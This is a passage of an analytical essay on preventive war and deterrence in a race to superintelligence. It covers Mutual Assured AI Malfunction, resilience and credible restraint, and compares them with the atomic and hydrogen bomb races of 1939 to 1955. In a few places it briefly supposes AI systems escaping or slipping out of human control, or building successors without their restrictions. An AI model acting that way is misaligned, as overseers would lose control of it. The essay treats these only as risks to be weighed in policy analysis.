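Those who think a lead would be decisive reply that self-improvement would lengthen it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the leader could use its AI to interfere with its rivals' work. Kokotajlo's reasoning about faster change applies here too. If automation made research ten times as fast, a seven-month delay would equal almost six years of progress at the old rate.

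Theft could still erase such a lead, though Delaney notes that the thief might lack the chips to use the model as effectively. Countries with no leading AI company can use open-weight models, which Epoch AI finds have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. They would lose that help if developers stopped releasing their strongest models.

For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A state with a slow bureaucracy could be exposed even if AI advanced at a moderate pace. The sceptics' case therefore weakens as the change becomes more sudden and harder for rivals to see. Even if the change were sudden and hidden, an attacker would risk losing its cities if its untested plan failed.

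### Acting on a mistaken belief

Both sides accept Mueller's point that leaders may act on a false belief in a decisive lead. Weisiger expects first-mover advantages to be small and thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Pimpale expects a large advantage and warns that governments may enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and target each other's AI industries before anyone has built the systems they fear.

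A state that overestimates its own AI system has some protection against acting on that mistake, because its generals must explain how an untested strike would work. Fearon therefore thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. A frightened rival needs much less evidence to react, only a suspicion that its missiles may soon be useless. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to have been partly a response to American missile defences, although no existing defence could reliably stop Russia's missiles.

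Mistakes of this kind may be most likely early on. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, new technologies often go through a period of hype in which people overestimate how well they work. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, but acknowledges that nuclear deterrence would be hard to overcome.

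Fear can also keep the leader racing. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, but in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds that Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. People in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say clearly how large it would have to be.

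## Proposals to prevent attack: threatened sabotage, resilience and restraint

A rival may attack to stop a lead that would never have been decisive, so judging its own technology correctly is not enough to keep the leading power safe. It also has to change what the rival expects to gain by attacking or lose by waiting. Strategists have suggested making it known in advance what would provoke sabotage, making it possible for the side that comes second to survive, and finding promises of restraint that a frightened rival could believe.

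### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly a prediction. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the government to act in either case, because its survival is at stake. They also think that large AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could raise the project's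 cost to several hundred billion dollars. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers realise it.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. But nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on sabotaging a rival's project first to remove the dangerous capability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call this pre-emption, although it is closer to prevention. A saboteur that acts first does not need forces that could survive a nuclear attack. It can even stay anonymous, because a project that will probably fail is a bad investment regardless of who sabotages it.

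The rest of the proposal advises governments on how to keep the stand-off from becoming a war. They would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, with physical attack among the most extreme steps. They would build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors in so that rivals could tell whether the AI was meant for consumers or for gaining dominance. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want the stand-off to allow time for better arrangements, not to last for decades.

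The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that the threat of sabotage adds too little to what a state already loses by holding back. The state loses its programme whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it. If superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, pursuing it costs 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of wrecking the project, then pursuing it is still worth 5 on average (10% of 100, minus 5), while giving up is worth nothing. With these numbers, the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 95% of the time.

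Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which slows it down. If protection raised the project's cost from 5 to 15, a 90% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the state. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If it cut that chance to 80%, the project's expected value would again be 5, and the state would go ahead.

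Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either side could carry out the threat. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The threat also gives each state a reason to move faster, because a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that if coming second is fatal, each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from launching first.

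### Knowing when to act

A state that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry out the threat. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that it would know. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. American officials followed Chinese AI closely for years, and the Chinese company DeepSeek still surprised them with its R1 model in January 2025. Second, progress may come in bursts that end before anyone can respond. Third, the work is spread over many laboratories. Fourth, spying to watch a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal it, so the watching could itself cause a crisis.

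Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a surge towards superintelligence. Even good intelligence would produce many such mistakes if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Suppose also that spies detect 80% of real breakthroughs but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time. If it waited for better evidence, it would miss more real breakthroughs.

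Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do draw a line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, each generation building the next. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections it would take months to years. If it did prove too fast, they think inspections could support an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

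They add that a red line can restrain a rival without being exact. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, though nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but the change from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them would happen inside a laboratory, probably gradually, as people checked fewer of the steps.

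Their broadest reply is that the critics are describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They say poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without a doctrine. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that governments would otherwise leave each other's laboratories alone, but a weaker one to the RAND researchers' fear that a standing threat would make matters worse by locking both sides into "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that knows its data centres are targets has more reason to hide them, which leaves its rivals less able to see what it is doing and more likely to assume the worst.

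Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could provide one. If they are right, MAIM could develop into an arms-control agreement with a means of enforcement. But without inspections, MAIM is a plan to launch preventive attacks based on poor information.

### Planning against a Chinese breakthrough

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, makes nine recommendations in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Two of them concern a Chinese breakthrough. He says the United States should run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

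Stokes considers options including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Despite that headline, he recommends studying intervention, not carrying it out.

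Other parts of Stokes's argument weaken the case for an attack. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He also allows that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight. An honest exercise might therefore find no moment at which attacking a nuclear power was worth the risk. Preparing to steal the technology could do more for stability, since, as Mueller argued, a state that expects to steal a breakthrough can accept its rival making it first. Stokes also wants AGI on the agenda of talks with China. The Chinese and American leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel on AI.

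For MAIM to work, each side's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, and a public report like this one helps to make it so. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, likened talk of such strikes to terrorism and stressed how close the think tank is to the US government. It called for international cooperation on AI, but it treated the report as another step in an American campaign to contain Chinese technology, not as a warning to avoid a particular kind of research. A newspaper commentary is poor evidence of what Chinese planners think, but this one suggests that a rival can understand the threat clearly without learning which research would provoke sabotage.

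### Riding out the transition

A holder could instead try to make sabotage, and even losing the race, less damaging. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard an all-out race as itself a danger to the United States. In their view, the race is driven by the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to let the country avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. It would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

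Resilience makes a strike less rewarding, and it can also reduce the pressure to race. In the RAND model of two countries choosing their pace, coming first was worth 100 and coming second 40, and only an added danger greater than 12 could stop a country from speeding up alone. Suppose that strong American defences raised the value of second place to 70 for the United States and, by preventing Chinese domination, lowered the value of first place to 70 for China. The gap between first and second would shrink from 60 to 30 for both countries, and an added danger greater than 6 would make joint caution stable. One country's preparations could therefore reduce the incentive to race for both, without a treaty or much trust.

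However, China would have to see the preparations as defensive. A system that defeats Chinese AI weapons could also protect the United States from retaliation after an American attack.

Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI development. Each would need good intelligence about the other's progress, and the United States would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, the United States would protect its infrastructure, disperse and conceal parts of its AI industry, and prepare society to keep functioning during disruptions. Mazarr thinks that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, because it would keep both sides permanently ready to make one.

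He is confident because he expects superintelligence to arrive differently, in a thousand small steps, with rapid progress in some fields and little in others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the products, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. The more pressing dangers would be an engineered pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or a system that escaped control.

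Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold in AI development could change this assessment. Resilience gives a country time to adapt, which is useful if a rival's advantage grows over several years. It would be much less useful if a self-improving AI found new weaknesses faster than the defenders could repair them. MAIM is meant for that second case, so its supporters and those of resilience disagree more about how fast the technology will advance than about strategy. Supporters of resilience can reply that the preparations would help under either forecast. According to another RAND paper, the ability to withstand damaging AI incidents may itself be a source of national advantage if such incidents become more common.

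A harder problem is that resilience does little to slow the race. Two countries determined not to fall decisively behind are still racing, and either could lose control of its system. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that risk reason enough for states to sabotage a reckless project. Mazarr includes work on AI alignment and control in his programme, but nothing in it would stop a rival that neglected such work. If both countries followed his advice on secrecy and concealed their AI infrastructure, each would also deny the other the knowledge that he considers essential to stability.

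### Making restraint believable

Even a resilient rival may fear that a superintelligent opponent would eventually break through its defences. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince such a rival that it would not threaten other countries' survival, which they call trampling, even if it had the power to do so. Since an aggressive government would give the same assurances as a peaceful one, they look at signals that cost something:

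| Type of cost | When the holder pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent to demonstrate good faith |
| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a base on an ally's territory |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds as security |

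A numerical example shows why the timing matters in the model. Suppose that a preventive war would reduce the holder's payoff by 50, and that using an overwhelming lead to dominate others would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If a sunk cost would persuade the rival not to attack, the restrained government would accept one of up to 50. The aggressive government would accept one of up to 150, because it would avoid the war and also keep its chance to dominate. Accepting a sunk cost therefore doesn't show that a government is restrained, and accepting a very large one might even suggest that it is aggressive.

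A penalty for breaking the promise works better. A penalty of 60 still leaves the aggressive government with a gain of 40 from trampling, but a penalty of 100 or more removes its reason to break its word. The rival can then rely on the promise even though it still cannot tell which kind of government it faces.

Penalties that large are hard to find, because most would hurt the holder less as it grew stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world would have little to fear from foreign disapproval. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest call this extreme form of the commitment problem the power shift problem.

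Their most concrete answer is for the United States to keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A dominant United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike two targets at once. More speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that disables important American assets if the United States strikes first. Both would need a detector that neither side could fool, although each side would have good reasons to try. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such schemes are well outside normal security policy, and that it is far from obvious that the United States should agree to them.

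In theory, the strongest assurance would be to make trampling impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. A rival would have to verify that every system it knew about behaved this way and that no secret systems existed. An AI with this restriction might still invent something useful for conquest while working on ordinary science, or help build a successor without the restriction. Developers could try to make each generation pass the restriction on to the next, but that would be dangerous if the restriction turned out to be bad and nobody could remove it.

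None of this removes the other obstacle, that a peaceful government may change its intentions. To address this "type shift" problem, Patell and Guest suggest continuous diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Some of these measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might persuade China that such weapons were coming.

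The government's promises may also have to cover private companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject this approach because they think no state could trust a rival with superintelligence. They think American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately, and that partial trust may be enough. Suppose a rival attacks only if it sees more than a 30% chance that the United States will gain a decisive lead and abuse it. If the rival is certain that America will gain the lead, it will hold back as long as it puts the chance of abuse below 30%. If it thinks the lead is only 50% likely, that threshold rises to 60%. A rival that expects to catch up later needs the assurances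 to last only until then. Restraint is therefore most practical early on, while the power of the technology is still uncertain.

### What the rival must see and believe

All these strategies work by changing a rival's expectations, but they place very different demands on it:

| Strategy | What the rival must observe | What it must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Where the line is, and that others can see it approaching the line | Others would dare to attack if it crossed, and would leave it alone if it did not |
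| Resilience | Defences and spare capacity that would survive a shock | It would gain little by attacking or by coming first |
| Restraint | Penalties or limits that bind the holder, and no secret systems | These will still bind a far stronger holder under different leaders |

Resilience requires the least knowledge and trust from the rival, because a country that can absorb an attack is better off even if the rival never notices its preparations and attacks anyway. Restraint requires the most, because the rival has to confirm that something does not exist and then trust a future government. Threatened sabotage requires both sides to have good information, since the state making the threat has to watch the rival as closely as the rival watches it. It is also the only one of the three in which a false alarm leads directly to an attack.

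A government could not simply adopt all of these proposals. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily fortified AI project as evidence of hostile intent, while Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr want the AI industry to be hard to disable. This is Jervis's security dilemma again, because the same defences would protect both a hospital's AI service and an attempt to dominate the world. Governments might reduce the conflict by protecting the data centres that run existing services and leaving the largest training sites open to inspection, but this would work only while the two kinds of site remained distinct.

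Restraint is easier to combine with resilience, as Mazarr's strategy does, than with threatened sabotage. If the United States rehearses how to stop a Chinese breakthrough, it will find it harder to persuade China that it would use its own breakthrough with restraint.

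## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1955

The atomic bomb is the closest historical parallel to a decisive AI capability, because the United States expected others to seek it too and had to choose several times whether to build it, use it, share it or stop. In the 1940s Americans debated early versions of all three strategies. Some officers wanted to attack a rival's programme before it succeeded, some scientists suggested scattering cities so the country could survive an attack, and others hoped that renouncing the weapon would win a rival's trust.

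### The race with Germany

In late 1938, experiments by two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Physicists who had fled the Nazis realised that fission might make a bomb possible, and that Hitler's scientists would realise it too. In August 1939 one of these refugees, Leo Szilard, helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of this danger. The United States began a research programme that grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and had two bombs ready for use by August 1945.

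The scientists said their main motive was fear of Germany. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), who worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that they had lived in constant fear of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe.

Germany was barely in the race. It decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. In December of that year, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Werner Heisenberg's group had still not produced one when Germany surrendered, so on this step alone Germany was more than two years behind. It also had no plants for making bomb material on anything like the American scale.

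Historians disagree about why Germany failed to build a bomb. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, considers several explanations. The Nazis had driven out many of Germany's best physicists, and those who stayed may have been incompetent. Heisenberg later suggested that he and his colleagues had been reluctant to arm Hitler. Perhaps only the United States had the industry and the "big science" for such a project, in which case even brilliant and willing German physicists would have failed.

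Nobody in Washington could have been sure of any of this in 1942, and Germany had led the world in nuclear physics. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a big enough lead can take every precaution. The Manhattan Project could not take advantage of its lead because the people running it did not know how large the lead was.

### Carrying on without a rival

An American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. If the American project had existed only to beat Germany, it could have stopped then, eight months before the first test.

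Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, is famous for quitting the project. He explains his reasons in *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

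Rotblat published this account four decades later, and Wellerstein (2012) warns in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the usual version is too simple. Security officers had a file accusing Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that their evidence was fabricated, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was concern for his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so his departure could not set an example for his colleagues, whatever his motives.

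Rotblat also asked why others stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to worry about the bomb's future once peace came. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. In his view, most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

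According to the CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue the work, although they knew that Japan could not build a bomb. For many, fear of a nuclear arms race after the war was replacing fear of Germany. Scientists who expected such a race could see it as a reason to continue as easily as a reason to stop, since they might want America to have a lead when it began.

The government had never made the project conditional on a German threat. In April 1945 Groves told the new president, Harry Truman, that the target had always been Japan. According to the Office of Net Assessment study, however, the United States would have bombed Germany first if the weapon had been ready in time. Groves was writing when Germany was nearly beaten, so he may have made the earlier plans sound more consistent than they were. Either way, the project had acquired other purposes by the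 time Germany, the original rival, was defeated.

This is the best historical evidence that a race can outlast the rival that started it. But the war was still going on and the work was nearly finished, so a peacetime laboratory with years of work ahead might find it easier to stop.

### Whether to use it

Franck and colleagues sent their report to the government in June 1945, five weeks before the first test. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly, because foreign scientists already understood the basic physics and Russia probably had uranium. They estimated that, after a first demonstration of the bomb, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

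Franck and colleagues thought a larger arsenal would not make the United States safe. An enemy could hide bombs in American cities and explode them all at once, and might be tempted to do so if it feared being outnumbered. Without an international agreement, they saw no protection except to disperse the country's industry and the populations of its big cities, so that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking.

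If an agreement was possible, they argued, America should first demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. A surprise attack on Japan might ruin the chance of an agreement, because the world would not trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning. If an agreement was impossible, they thought America should not reveal the bomb for the time being. A race would start as soon as others learned that the bomb worked, so each year of delay would give the United States another year to build up its lead.

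Suppose a rival needs four years to build a bomb once it knows one is possible. Revealing the bomb in 1945 then leads to a rival bomb in 1949, while waiting until 1948 to reveal it delays the rival bomb to 1952. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a capability that may soon expire should be used early, but the Chicago scientists pointed out that using the bomb could itself make the advantage expire sooner.

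They admitted that secrecy might fail. Congress might not pay for a weapon it had never seen, and a leak could start the race while American research was short of money. Soviet spies had in fact already penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Stalin had started a programme by 1943. But Holloway describes the Soviet effort as small until August 1945. Spies had told Stalin that the bomb was coming, but he signed the decree for a crash programme only on 20 August, two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima.

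The officials advising on the bomb's use had already reached a different conclusion. The Interim Committee, chaired by the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, recommended bombing Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Its preferred target was a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee estimated the American lead over the Soviet Union in production facilities at three to ten years. On 16 June the committee's Science Panel (1945), made up of four leading physicists, advised telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before it was used. But the physicists recognised an obligation to save American lives, and saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb in the war.

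In a 1960s book, the historian Gar Alperovitz argued that the United States dropped the bomb primarily to impress the Soviets. *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, a survey of the debate, attributes the book's impact partly to newly opened records and partly to unease about the Vietnam War.

*The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) presents the documents central to the dispute. In May 1945 Stimson wrote in his diary that the bomb would be America's "master card" in diplomacy. Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to delay his summit with Stalin until after the first test. Alperovitz treats this as evidence for his case, but historians as different as Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko deny that Truman timed the meeting to intimidate the Soviets.

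Truman said in a December 1945 speech that his decision had "nothing to do with Russia". Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* reproduces the speech and notes that it misrepresents the decision in many ways. The records show that news of the test made Truman more confident at the summit, where Churchill found him "a changed man".

Barton Bernstein argues, and Holloway agrees, that Truman mainly wanted to force Japan to surrender, and that the hope of an advantage over Stalin confirmed a choice he would have made anyway. This middle position fits the documents best. Stimson's diary shows that officials expected to benefit from having the bomb, but it is weaker evidence that they dropped it for that reason. Military planning had also been under way for months, and Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as a decision not to override existing plans.

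Truman may not have fully understood those plans. His first full briefing on the bomb, in April, lasted no more than 45 minutes. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be purely military, and Wellerstein thinks he believed this. On 10 August, when a third bomb was expected to be ready within about a week, he told his cabinet he had ordered a halt to atomic bombing because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people.

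Whatever Truman's motives, Stalin believed the Americans had used the bomb on Japan to deprive him of gains in East Asia and dictate the postwar settlement. His reaction depended on what he thought they intended, as the theory of the security dilemma would predict.

### Who should disarm first

Several American officials recognised early that the monopoly would not last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, warned Stimson of a global arms race and called for international inspection. But in October 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, said he had begged Stimson not to recommend international talks to Truman, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). Byrnes agreed with Groves that the government did not yet know enough to discuss cooperation.

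In June 1946 the American representative at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect everything else. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out how to enforce the ban.

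| | Comes first | Comes later | Danger for whoever acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American plan** | Inspection and international ownership | The United States gives up its bombs | The Soviet Union reveals its sites and gives up its programme while America is still armed |
| **Soviet plan** | The United States destroys its bombs | Inspection and enforcement | America disarms without knowing whether others are building bombs |

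Both governments had good reason to reject the order of steps the other proposed. Inspecting Soviet industry first would have given the United States a list of targets for its bombers, a problem that Coe and Vaynman also found in later arms control. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had nothing left to trade for inspection.

Moving in small steps might have reduced these dangers, for example if the Americans had dismantled a bomb each time the Soviets opened a group of sites. But the Americans could not give up their knowledge of how to build a bomb. After the last step, the United States could have rearmed quickly, while the Soviet Union would never have tested a weapon.

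The order of steps may not have been the only obstacle. Stalin's crash programme was ten months old when Baruch spoke. In 1946 the Soviet government set a target date for its first test, around the start of 1948 according to Holloway. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were going on. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet cooperation.

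### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 29 August 1949, but for most of that time it had very few. The historian David Rosenberg counted nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948, none of them assembled. The total reached about 170 by the end of 1949 and 300 a year later.

The early shortage of bombs was partly a choice. In July 1945, Truman received a schedule with seven or more new bombs expected in December alone. At that rate, the United States could have made more than 80 in 1946.

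The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little obvious influence over Stalin. At a conference in London in September 1945, American diplomats hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible. Stalin instead told his officials to show "tenacity and steadfastness", because a concession might look like weakness and invite more pressure. According to Holloway, the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise.

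Some people wanted to use the bomb to keep the monopoly, through a preventive war or the threat of one. The political scientist George Quester lists them in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), which Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*. They include Churchill, Groves, the mathematician John von Neumann and the air force general Curtis LeMay. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the fullest case, reasoning that a war in which only one side had nuclear weapons would kill far fewer people than a later war in which both did. After the Soviet test he favoured accommodation with Moscow, which is consistent with that reasoning because a preventive war would no longer have been one-sided.

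The idea of preventive war also circulated inside the government. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini tests reported that offence would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman and told him that such a shift in policy was a political decision (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). Truman never made the shift, and he later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace". When General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, publicly recommended a preventive war in 1950, the air force removed him from his post.

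Scholars disagree about how close preventive war came to being policy. The Office of Net Assessment study finds that officials never seriously considered it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg began with a similar view, but his research convinced him that the impulse was much stronger than most scholars realised. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, praise his evidence, though Betts thinks he is a little too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war. Gentile's documents support Trachtenberg on how common the idea was among officers, but they also show that it never became official policy.

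Why did the United States hold back? The Office of Net Assessment study finds a weakness in each of the practical explanations:

- American scientists expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. But even a ten-year warning should have prompted a debate.
- The United States had too few bombs. But it could have made more.
- The Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. But the West had chosen to disarm so quickly after the war.
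- Bombing would not have made the Soviet Union surrender. But Japan had just surrendered after two bombs.

The study concludes that the main reason was moral, because Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars. Quester also argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood.

The military reasons were stronger than this list suggests. In May 1949 a committee of officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country, and might unite its people behind the government. War planners of the time expected the Soviets to occupy much of Western Europe, so the Allies would have had to fight their way back, as they had in 1944. The study's objections show that the government could have prepared for a preventive war if it had wanted one, but not that such a war would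 have been attractive with the forces it had.

The theory of preventive war predicts that the temptation to attack is strongest when a country is about to lose a large advantage and could win a decisive war with tolerable losses. In 1946 the American advantage was certain to shrink, but nine unassembled bombs could not have decided a war. The theory implies that the temptation should have grown with the arsenal. It did not end with the first Soviet test, because the Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of December 1949. In April 1950 NSC 68, a government paper, warned that Moscow would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack on America within four or five years. The most public calls for preventive war came that summer, from Anderson and from the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews.

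The theory therefore predicts fairly well when people would argue for an attack. It is harder to say whether the theory explains why no attack came, because until 1950 moral objections and military weakness were both reasons for restraint. A better test is 1953, when the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 120. President Eisenhower still rejected a preventive war, but by then Soviet bombs could have destroyed the capitals of his European allies.

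The Korean War offers some separate evidence about moral restraint, since using a few atomic bombs against North Korean or Chinese forces would not have required defeating the Soviet Union. Truman never seriously considered using them. Officials who studied the option found few good targets, and feared a wider war and the reaction of allies. Eisenhower was more willing, but he and his secretary of state complained in 1953 about a "tabu" that set atomic weapons apart. Both practical obstacles and moral revulsion discouraged the use of the bomb in Korea too.

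### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led the United States to consider a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It uses a fission bomb to ignite thermonuclear fuel, and its power is limited only by the need to deliver it. The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that one bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

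The commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, met in October 1949 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The majority wrote in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949) that the danger to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage".

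The advisers thought that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets alone built a hydrogen bomb, the United States could answer it with its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs. In terms of the race models, they believed that coming second would do little harm. Supporters of the weapon believed that even a brief Soviet monopoly would put the West in great danger.

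In a minority statement, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because existing instruments would probably detect a test.

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would develop the bomb. People who were at the deciding meeting recalled that he asked whether the Russians could build one, and that their answer settled the matter. The results of the two races were similar:

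| | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First atomic bomb test** | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| **First test of a full "superbomb" design** | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |

The Office of Net Assessment study calls the second race, for the hydrogen bomb, a dead heat. The first American device was the size of a three-storey building, and the Soviets tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953. But the Americans had mastered the basic design three years earlier.

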